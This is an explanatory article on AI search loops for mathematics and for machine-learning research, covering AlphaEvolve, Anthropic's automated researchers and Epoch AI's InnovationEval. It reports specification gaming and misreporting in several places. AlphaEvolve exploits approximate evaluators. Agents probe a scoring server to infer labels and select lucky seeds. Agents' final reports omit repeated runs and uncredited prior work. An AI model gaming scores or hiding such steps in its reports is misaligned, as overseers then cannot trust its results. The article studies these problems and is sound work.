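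Google DeepMind first tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. The company published details only of the successes, and Davis asked for the rest. Georgiev and colleagues later reported on all 67 problems in their own study, including those they tried only briefly. They don't give an exact count, but AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved it in several. Some of the matched results are already known to be optimal, so they can't be improved.

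| Problem (which direction is better) | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a 64×64 grid with no isosceles triangle (higher) | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (lower) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Volume of a sofa that can turn two corners in a 3D corridor (higher) | 1.770 | at least 1.81 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 |
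| Length of a sequence in Erdős' discrepancy problem (higher) | 1,160 | 380 |
| Lower bound on the density of primes (higher) | 0.993 | 0.938 |

The last two rows are failures, although the researchers had made the prime-number problem harder by not telling AlphaEvolve what it was working on.

Some of the new records were soon beaten. On the second autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962, and two mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with a standard numerical method. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve again for longer, it also found that this kind of method worked, combined it with other tricks and reached 0.961. On sums and differences of sets, mathematicians overtook AlphaEvolve with 1.1731 by returning to ideas from the older constructions.

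Recognizing a record also requires knowing the literature. AlphaEvolve's bound of 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, which Gideoni and colleagues used for comparison, improved on one earlier construction, but mathematicians had already obtained a smaller value, 0.3283, with a different family of functions. When Georgiev and colleagues later gave AlphaEvolve that family, it reached 0.3216. An unpublished result by other mathematicians is lower still, at 0.3102.

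Setting up a problem took Georgiev and colleagues a few hours on average. Other users may take longer, since the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed many months.

### What expert hints changed

AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the instructions. Sometimes a single fact was enough to improve its results. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. In a plane with *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve left out roughly *q* log *q* on its own. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number and eventually matched the full figure, which is about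 eleven times *q* log *q* when *q* = 10,201.

In other cases, AlphaEvolve needed researchers to supply a method. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to *n*. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} does this for *n* = 6. Its score is the square of its size divided by *n*, here 16/6 = 2.667, and lower is better. The best known score was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers, and AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it without help. After the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets, it reached 2.6390.

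Even good advice did not always lead to a good result. Erdős' discrepancy problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums all stay between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve slowed down after reaching a length of 200. When advised to try sequences whose terms multiply in a regular way, it reached 380 in the same time, still far below the known maximum of 1,160.

These hints supplied mathematical facts and methods, which may be why they helped more than the expert prompt that Gideoni and colleagues tested.

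In one case AlphaEvolve's results led researchers to discover their own mistake. Georgiev and colleagues were studying an inequality with two adjustable constants that relates the roots of a polynomial to the roots of its derivative. They thought they knew every pair of constants for which it always holds, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out the other pairs. It could not rule out all of them. When the researchers looked at the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked the condition that the roots must add up to zero. They then conjectured two stronger inequalities, and another mathematician proved both.

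### How approximate checks went wrong

Circle packings can be checked exactly, but many evaluators in mathematics have to approximate something, such as the area under a curve. AlphaEvolve repeatedly found candidates that scored well only because of the approximation.

This happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which asked for a function with certain properties. Candidates could be any function, and the evaluator estimated areas numerically. If an evaluator measures a curve's height only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, its estimate misses most of the area under tall spikes between those points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited the estimate in a similar way and got impossibly high scores. On related problems, the researchers allowed only functions made of flat steps of equal width, whose areas a program can calculate exactly.

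Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible connections. Mathematicians have already proved that the answer is a curve made of arches that bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve had to approximate this curve with 100 networks, each giving one point on or above it. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. But a straight line between two points on the same arch passes below the arch, through combinations of connections and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and it scored better than the proven optimum.

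Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every network, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve. They had noticed the error because they knew the answer, but on an open problem they could have mistaken the same score for a record.

A language model used as part of an evaluator can have similar weaknesses. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified a hidden function by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that had been given the function. AlphaEvolve found that certain wordings made the model include the function's formula in its reply, and the best programs then only got better at extracting the formula. The researchers stopped the leak by limiting the model's answers to "yes" or "no", but the model often answered difficult questions wrongly.

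An exact check can be slow, so it may be practical to search with a fast approximation and confirm the result exactly. For the uncertainty inequality, the researchers compared two evaluators, a fast one that rounded its numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. Epoch AI's checker for 4×4 matrices does not accept decimals, so "0.5" has to be written as "1/2".

### Records for less than thirty dollars

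By 2026, people outside large laboratories could run this kind of search cheaply. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. AlphaEvolve can also be cheap to run on easy problems. Georgiev and colleagues ran it many times with a small model and beat the published bound on the first autocorrelation inequality for a few dollars.

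The loop in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* set ten records for packings of 101 to 114 circles. It ran overnight on a home computer, with Claude Fable 5.1 writing the candidates. An independent checker that allowed no overlap confirmed every packing, and Packomania, the website that maintains the records, accepted them.

However, the loop contributed little to these results. Its starting program, a fairly simple optimiser, had beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything. The loop then raised the total score over 12 packing sizes by only about 1%, and almost all of the gain came from the first five rounds, which cost $4.96 of the $27.72 total.

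The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles. Adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. The loop broke no records for 26 and 32 circles, where AlphaEvolve and other systems had already competed.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a cheap loop can produce new mathematics. It applies OpenEvolve to the problem of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold if no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine crossings. For a grid with 11 rows and 21 columns, a computer can quickly check all 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns.

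Each candidate program returned two grids. The first had to obey the rule and scored higher the more ones it contained, with a large bonus for a new record. The second could break the rule but earned a small reward if it did so less often than a random grid would, so programs could also score for partial progress.

For the 11×21 grid, the loop found an arrangement with 116 ones. Other mathematicians had already proved that no arrangement could have more, so 116 is the exact maximum. The loop also reached the proven upper limit for two other sizes, with 121 and 132 ones. For another 41 sizes, it produced the first explicit lower bounds that Bhan and colleagues know of, but these don't reach the known upper limits. Each size cost between $15 and $30.

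Bhan and colleagues also tested the loop on seven sizes for which mathematicians already knew the answer, and it reached that answer for only four. Many of the 41 new bounds are therefore probably too low.

### What a construction leaves open

A construction cannot prove that nothing better exists. The loop found the grid with 116 ones, but the proof that no grid can have 117 had to come from outside the loop.

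A search can refute a conjecture by finding one counterexample. Georgiev and colleagues looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including those of Sendov, Crouzeix and Sidorenko, and found none. This is some evidence that easy counterexamples don't exist, but it doesn't prove the conjectures. When a search fails, the remaining error can still be informative. AlphaEvolve took two hours to find an arrangement of seven equal, infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other, with an error of about 10⁻²³. With eight cylinders, it could not reduce the error below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the maximum.

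Researchers may also learn very little from a record. The function behind the 0.961 result has 50,000 steps, and its shape is too irregular to plot properly. Two of the seven best programs that Bhan and colleagues found did little more than print a finished grid. To get results that were easier to understand, Georgiev and colleagues sometimes asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for every size of a problem, and scored it on many sizes at once. AlphaEvolve was better at finding general patterns when they showed it only its solutions for small sizes. One such construction, for Nikodym sets in three dimensions, was too complicated to analyse, but it gave the researchers the idea for a simpler and better one.

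Even a valid construction can suggest a false pattern. One problem is to find a set of *N* numbers that produces few different sums and few different products modulo a prime. The best known sets produce about *N*^(3/2). For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The researchers analysed these sets and concluded that the advantage came from the sets' small size and would become negligible as *N* grew.

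### Proof checkers as evaluators

An evaluator that can check proofs can score more than constructions. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its checker accepts or rejects the whole proof, so it can also verify a proof of a statement such as "no grid has 117 ones."

Georgiev and colleagues combined both kinds of check on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a finite grid. AlphaEvolve found a small three-dimensional set that worked for a whole class of primes. Deep Think, a reasoning model, derived a formula for its size and proved it, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the researchers checked it by hand.

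A proof checker guides a search less well than the penalty for overlapping spheres, because an almost correct proof fails just like a hopeless one. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Formal proof is not always necessary, however. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents hard discovery problems whose answers an ordinary program can check.

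### Single prompts instead of a loop

A person can also get new mathematics from a language model without a loop, by stating the problem in a single prompt and asking for a complete solution. The model may reason at length before it answers, but no outer loop scores its candidates and builds on the best ones, so an expert or a proof checker needs to check the answer.

Language models have also answered questions that have no obvious score for a loop to improve. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, OpenAI's internal Astra model produced ten results that resolve or advance longstanding problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the existence of non-sofic groups. Both of these results concern infinite algebraic structures, for which it is hard to design a score that rises with partial progress.

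Iteration against a score probably still has an advantage when the answer is a large, irregular object, such as a function with 50,000 steps. A model is unlikely to produce such an object by reasoning alone, but a search program can improve it a little at a time. For problems that need a new argument, a stronger model prompted once may do better than a weaker one that can measure thousands of attempts. Georgiev and colleagues had already concluded that AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights.

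## Scores from training experiments: inventing machine-learning methods

A computer can check a list of circles in a fraction of a second, but scoring a new training method can take hours, because the loop has to train a model with it and then test that model. Two studies tested whether agents could invent useful methods this way. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents did far better than two human researchers. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report for Epoch AI that newer models fell far short of a technique from a recent paper.

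### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic chose a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and these judgements will become less reliable if models come to understand the questions better than people do. To study this in advance, researchers use a small, weak model in place of people. This model, the teacher, labels the training examples, some of them wrongly. The researchers then train a stronger model, the student, on those labels and test whether it can outperform the teacher.

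The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *c* is the accuracy the same student reaches with correct labels, then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Suppose the teacher picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and the student would do so 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 65% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of

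(65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25.

A PGR of 0 means the student performs as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it performs as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. The PGR is negative if the student performs worse than the teacher.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the study in full. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems and to programming problems were correct, served mainly to test whether methods transferred.

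### Nine agents against two researchers

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another only on those the teacher had labeled with high confidence. The third used the strong model's existing knowledge, without the teacher. The fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that would help the teacher judge better. Their best PGR was 0.23.

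Anthropic then ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 for five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model fees. Each agent planned its own experiments in a separate workspace, and the agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. They had no access to the correct labels. Each agent submitted its student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR, and there was no limit on submissions. The best method reached 0.97. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 80%, this would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

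The agents did worse in development runs when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing. With more freedom, they often ran a small test of an idea's main assumption before running a full experiment. Wen and colleagues also prefer agents with this freedom to evolutionary search, because an evolutionary loop may drop an idea after one bad score, while an agent can read the training log, find that a setting made the training unstable, and try again. They did not test these impressions at full scale.

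### A method that estimates the teacher's errors

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. A method called EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, tries to work out which of the teacher's labels are wrong:

1. Before any training, the method asks the strong model which of the two answers is better. It uses several wordings and presents the answers in both orders. Three wordings, for example, give six estimates of how strongly the model prefers one answer.
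2. For each pair of answers, it records the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much the estimates vary, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses this information to estimate how often the teacher is wrong about each kind of example. It has no correct labels to compare with, so it looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. It combines the strong model's preference with the teacher's label, and gives the label less weight where the teacher is less reliable. The result is a probability that each answer is the better one.
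5. It trains the student on these probabilities. The trained student then makes its own predictions, which the method uses to improve its estimates of the teacher's errors. It repeats this once more.

The fourth step is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. On examples like this, the teacher chooses B 80% of the time when B is better, and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then

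(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54.

The student learns from a label that slightly favours A, although the teacher chose B. If the teacher chose B half the time whichever answer was better, its choice would carry no information, and the probability would stay at 0.7.

Statisticians have estimated the error rates of unreliable human labellers in a similar way since the 1970s, so this method is a new combination of known parts. Some of the agents' other ideas were simpler. In one, the student was trained first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them with smaller adjustments. This method resembles one the researchers had tuned, which used only the confident labels, but it scored 0.68, about three times as high as the researchers' best.

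Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They found most of the methods intuitive but called a few alien, such as one that keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the text. The methods' complexity rose at first and then levelled off, while the PGR continued to rise.

### Agents that settle on the same ideas

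Each of the nine agents had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example received. Anthropic also ran a team of nine agents without suggestions, which soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic reports that this team's score was almost three times the human score of 0.23 but still far below 0.97.

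To measure the loss of variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i* at a given time, the variety in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Nine agents working on nine different families would give 3.17 bits. If seven worked on self-training and the other two each worked on a different family, the figure would fall to 0.99. Variety collapsed quickly in the team without suggestions but not in the team that received them.

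More specific instructions did not help. When Claude wrote a large pool of detailed ideas in advance, many were again about self-training, and many that sounded good did not work. The agents then spent computing time on ideas they would otherwise have abandoned early. Evolutionary loops use islands to counter the same loss of variety, but here a one-line suggestion per agent was enough. Anthropic compared only one full team of each kind, so part of the difference in scores may be luck.

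### Transfer to other data and to Claude

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods from the chat task to the mathematics and programming tasks. They could retune the methods' settings but did not add or remove any parts. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where its score was still about double the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It relied heavily on what the strong model could do before training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

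The result on mathematics is good evidence that the agents found something more general than a quirk of the chat data, but both tests used the same small models. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

According to Wen and colleagues, this trial tested EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as a test of the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. EM Posterior illustrates how a method can depend on its original setting, because it needs the strong model to have useful preferences before training. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 to choose between two answers with a single letter, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the starting preference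 for A had been 50% instead of 70%, B would have remained the favoured answer, with a probability of 67%. The researchers suspect that letting the model reason before choosing would have helped, but they did not try it.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found several ways to raise the PGR that none of the researchers had predicted. Some relied on patterns in the data. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the programming task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those models were more often right. They also ran the programs to see which ones worked. This is usually a sensible way to judge code, but the goal here was to learn from a weak teacher, and running the code bypassed both the teacher and the student.

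Other tricks used the scoring server. Agents trained the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), kept the model that scored highest by chance, and sometimes used it to train the next generation of models. They also changed individual predictions and inferred the correct label from whether the PGR rose or fell.

Anthropic disqualified the results in which it detected such tricks. Wen and colleagues had also kept the search on the chat data, where shortcuts were harder to find. Testing on a different kind of question would not have exposed all the shortcuts, because those on the mathematics and programming data also worked on the test questions, which were separate and often harder. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents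 planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

Unlimited scoring also makes the 0.97 result harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data had in effect become validation data, so some of the lead may come from selecting methods that happened to score well on that data. The figures for mathematics and programming are more trustworthy because the agents did not develop the two methods on those tasks.

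### Matching a technique from an unseen paper

In Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, Owen and Bye gave agents a training problem and compared their solutions with a technique that people had already invented, described in a paper published too recently for the agents' models to have seen. The models could succeed with a different technique if it was about as good.

The technique is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, and comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It applies to the stage of training in which a language model practises on questions and learns from whether its answers are correct. In the usual method, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Training makes the attempt more or less likely according to

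*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − average reward of all attempts at the question.

If one of four attempts is correct and earns a reward of 1, that attempt gets 0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. Every token in an attempt gets the same number, even if a single token caused the mistake. If all four attempts fail, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

SDPO also uses the reason for the failure. The model sees its failed answer again, together with an error message or a successful attempt at the same question, and recalculates how probable each token of the answer should have been. The adjustment for a token is

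*A* = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

If a token had a probability of 0.6 and the feedback lowers it to 0.15, *A* = ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. A token whose probability stays the same has *A* = 0. The model is in effect its own teacher. The extra calculation takes little time because the model doesn't have to generate a new answer.

On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached an average accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. On programming problems, it reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2%. The GRPO baseline was strong because Hübotter and colleagues had added several recent improvements and tuned its settings.

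### What the two models achieved and reported

Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The agents had to come up with an idea, implement it, run the experiments and write up the result.

Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying methods it had already learned, but its technique made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. 15% of SDPO's average gain on science questions and tool use would be about half a percentage point.

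The agents' own reports gave a better impression. When they stopped making progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only briefly and only for some measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out.

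Both reports also barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on, and explained the new mechanisms in detail even though these had little effect. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result, which reduces the benefit of using agents.

### Models that knew the answer

By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, AI companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models made it possible to test whether lacking the paper's idea had been the main obstacle.

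GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its report, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, and that change added little to the score. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original SDPO result.

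Finding the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty. An agent also has to implement the method correctly, choose good settings, and work out whether a bad result comes from the idea or from a mistake in the code. Fable 5.1 gave up even though it could tell from the paper that the method worked. An agent with an untested idea has even less reason to continue after a few failures.

### Why the results differ so much

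| | Anthropic | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working together | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, working separately |
| Human side | Four older methods, tuned for seven days | A successful new technique from a published paper |
| Budget | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | 3,000 processor-hours for each model |
| Result | 4.2 times the human score | 15% of the human gain |

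InnovationEval used the newer models, so model ability can't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from how strong the human work was in each comparison. Anthropic's researchers spent a week tuning existing methods, and nobody asked them to invent a better one. There must have been a lot of room above 0.23, since a small change to the order of the training data scored 0.68. In InnovationEval, researchers had carefully tuned both the baseline and the new technique. Epoch AI also picked a paper whose idea had worked. Many research projects fail, so a human team with the same baseline and budget might not have matched SDPO either.

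The two studies had enough computing time for numbers of experiments that differed by about a factor of three. A training run in Anthropic's study took less than two hours, so 800 agent-hours were enough for about 400 runs, one after another. Hübotter and colleagues' runs took about six hours on four processors, and at that rate 3,000 processor-hours would be enough for 125. This difference matters, but it's unlikely to explain on its own why one result was near-complete success and the other near-complete failure.

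Even very short experiments do not guarantee progress. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, where the best human program takes about two seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each used 100 million tokens and failed to beat it. Fable cut the time by 7.6% with a new way of shrinking the images, but people had to regrade its work because some of its apparent gains came from gaming the rules.

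A larger experiment included the two models from InnovationEval and got a very different result. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, in which 18 models worked on a NanoGPT speedrun. The aim was to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got the best result, 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

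These gains are unlikely to be luck, because a program had to pass a strict test over eight training runs to count as a record. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new methods, and the successful changes all resembled published ones. The agents could improve the score in many small steps with techniques they already knew, whereas InnovationEval required one new technique with a large effect. This difference may be why Fable 5 did so well in Prime Intellect's experiment and so badly on InnovationEval.

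Model size probably made little difference to the search itself. Anthropic's student had four billion parameters, and Hübotter and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion. But size does affect which methods work. SDPO relies on a model's ability to learn from feedback in its input, and SDPO's advantage grew with model size. Wen and colleagues found that ideas of this kind mostly failed on their small models. Agents that search with small models may therefore reject methods that would work well on larger ones.

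Unlimited scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. Anthropic's agents could test their methods against the final score throughout the search, while Owen and Bye discounted the gains that came from repeated runs. But selection on the chat data can't account for a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, so most of Anthropic's result would probably remain under a stricter test. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so exactly how much each contributed is unknown.

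### Research taste or a variety of ideas

Researchers often say that models lack research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are likely to work before testing them. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for this. Its agents succeeded in directions that the researchers would not have pursued, so the researchers' taste had been a poor guide. Wen and colleagues ask whether taste is necessary at all if only the results count, or whether a variety of ideas is enough. They add that an elegant method, such as estimating the probability that each label is correct, can do worse than simple self-training.

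An example from the NanoGPT runs supports the point about elegance. The model Kimi K3 used a small simulation to improve the numbers in one step of the training procedure. The new version looked almost perfect in theory, but in real training it raised the loss slightly, from 3.287 to 3.289.

However, people supplied some of the variety in Anthropic's study by writing the nine starting suggestions. Without those suggestions, the agents converged and did much worse. In the NanoGPT contest, variety alone did not determine how well the models did. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, yet the models that set a record closed between 7% and 82% of the gap. Prime Intellect attributes the difference to how the models chose experiments and interpreted the results.

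Weaker models rejected an idea after a single bad run or blamed it for a crash that their own code had caused. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own errors. Stronger models showed better judgment about experiments. They repeated borderline ones, retested old failures after the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

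Many research questions also have no score for picking the best of many attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the human authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs, and were bad at backing out of dead ends. AI as Normal Technology's commentary on these trials, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points out that most benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results.

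Agents can still speed up research if people provide the research taste. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they describe progress as exceptionally fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a month later, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, but METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR's estimate covers a company where people work alongside the agents, while the models in InnovationEval had to complete the whole project alone.

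## Gains that are only luck: choosing among noisy scores

Both agents in Epoch AI's test reran training because they knew one of the runs might score well by chance. A research loop can end up with a lucky score even when no agent is trying to get one, because it measures many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, which is usually partly due to luck.

### A hundred useless changes

Suppose a training program has a true loss of 0.9800, and a loop tries 100 changes that don't affect the loss. The loop measures the original program and each changed version once. Each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 0.9790 and 0.9810.

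The lowest of 100 such scores is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations below the true value. The best candidate therefore appears about 0.0025 better than the original program, although the two are equally good.

A greedy loop would keep several changes along the way. The first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original program, because both scores come from the same bell curve. The loop keeps the second only if its score is the best of the three so far, which has a chance of 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of changes it keeps is

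1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

This number doesn't depend on the size of the noise. The log would show a few quick gains and then slower ones, much like a real search that is running out of ideas:

| Useless changes tried | Average apparent gain of the best one | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0015 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0032 | 6.5 |

If the developer runs the winner again with a new random seed, its expected score is 0.9800, so the expected gain is zero. A single repeat is as noisy as the first run, but the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.0003, which is small enough to rule out a gain of 0.0025. The developer has to leave the original score out of this average, because the loop selected the candidate for that score.

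A lucky record can also block real gains. After the 100 useless changes, the score to beat is about 0.9775. A change that really lowers the loss by 0.001 scores 0.9790 on average and has only about a 7% chance of beating the record. The loop could avoid this by remeasuring the current version before each comparison, but it would then accept half of all useless changes.

### The optimizer's curse

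Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens whenever people choose the option with the highest estimated value. They should expect to be disappointed even if the estimates are unbiased (right on average), because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. With only three equally good options, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed some of their simulated figures.

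The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average. Let *x* be a candidate's measured gain over the original program, whose own score the developer knows precisely. Let *m* be the average true gain of the changes the loop proposes, *s* the standard deviation of those true gains, and *e* the standard deviation of the measurement error. If gains and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the candidate's true gain is

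*m* + *h*(*x* − *m*), where *h* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

The 100 useless changes have *m* = 0 and *s* = 0, so *h* = 0 and the estimated gain is zero for any *x*. If the true gains vary a little, with *s* = 0.0005 and *e* = 0.001, then *h* = 0.2, and a measured gain of 0.0025 shrinks to an estimated gain of 0.0005.

The estimate can even be negative, because most changes to a well-tuned program make it worse. If the average change raises the loss by 0.001, then *m* = −0.001, and the same measured gain of 0.0025 gives

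−0.001 + 0.2 × 0.0035 = −0.0003.

On average, a change with this apparent improvement would then do slight harm. It would be worth keeping only if its measured gain were more than 0.004.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this kind of model on loops in which a small language model rewrites its own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting requests to a bank, and solving mathematics word problems. The language model wrote four new versions in each round, and the researchers also measured every version on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements. When Hu and Tang picked the best version using 16 questions, its true lead over the average version was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. These percentages correspond to *h* in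 the formula, which predicted them fairly well.

Accepting harmful changes can undo earlier progress. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that improved a question-answering system and accepted five changes in a row. After the third, the system scored 0.09 higher than its starting version. The last two changes were "coin-flips" and reduced that gain to 0.01.

### From seed 42 to seed 137

The last kept improvement on the chart that accompanied autoresearch was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. This did not alter the network's design or the training method, so the loop had in effect measured the same program twice and kept the better score. Seed 137 did not help in a later session, and neither did a change to the learning-rate schedule that had looked useful before. "These things are fragile," Karpathy wrote in a comment that adlrocha quotes.

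A fair repeat of a run needs a new seed. Repeating it with the same seed might not have exposed the problem, because the program makes the same random choices each time and can produce almost the same lucky score.

Testing on new validation text might not have revealed that the gain came from a lucky seed either, because the model trained with seed 137 may really have been slightly better at predicting even text the loop had never used. That would be useful to a developer who wanted that one trained model. But Karpathy was looking for a better way to train models, and a seed that happens to help one model is unlikely to keep helping once the program or the model's size changes.

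Luck can't explain most of what autoresearch achieved. The news site VentureBeat reports that one overnight run lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in 126 experiments, an improvement of 0.028. Even if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.003, the best of 126 useless changes would appear only about 0.008 better. Noise is a bigger problem for the small gains near the end of a run, when the loop has already found the large ones.

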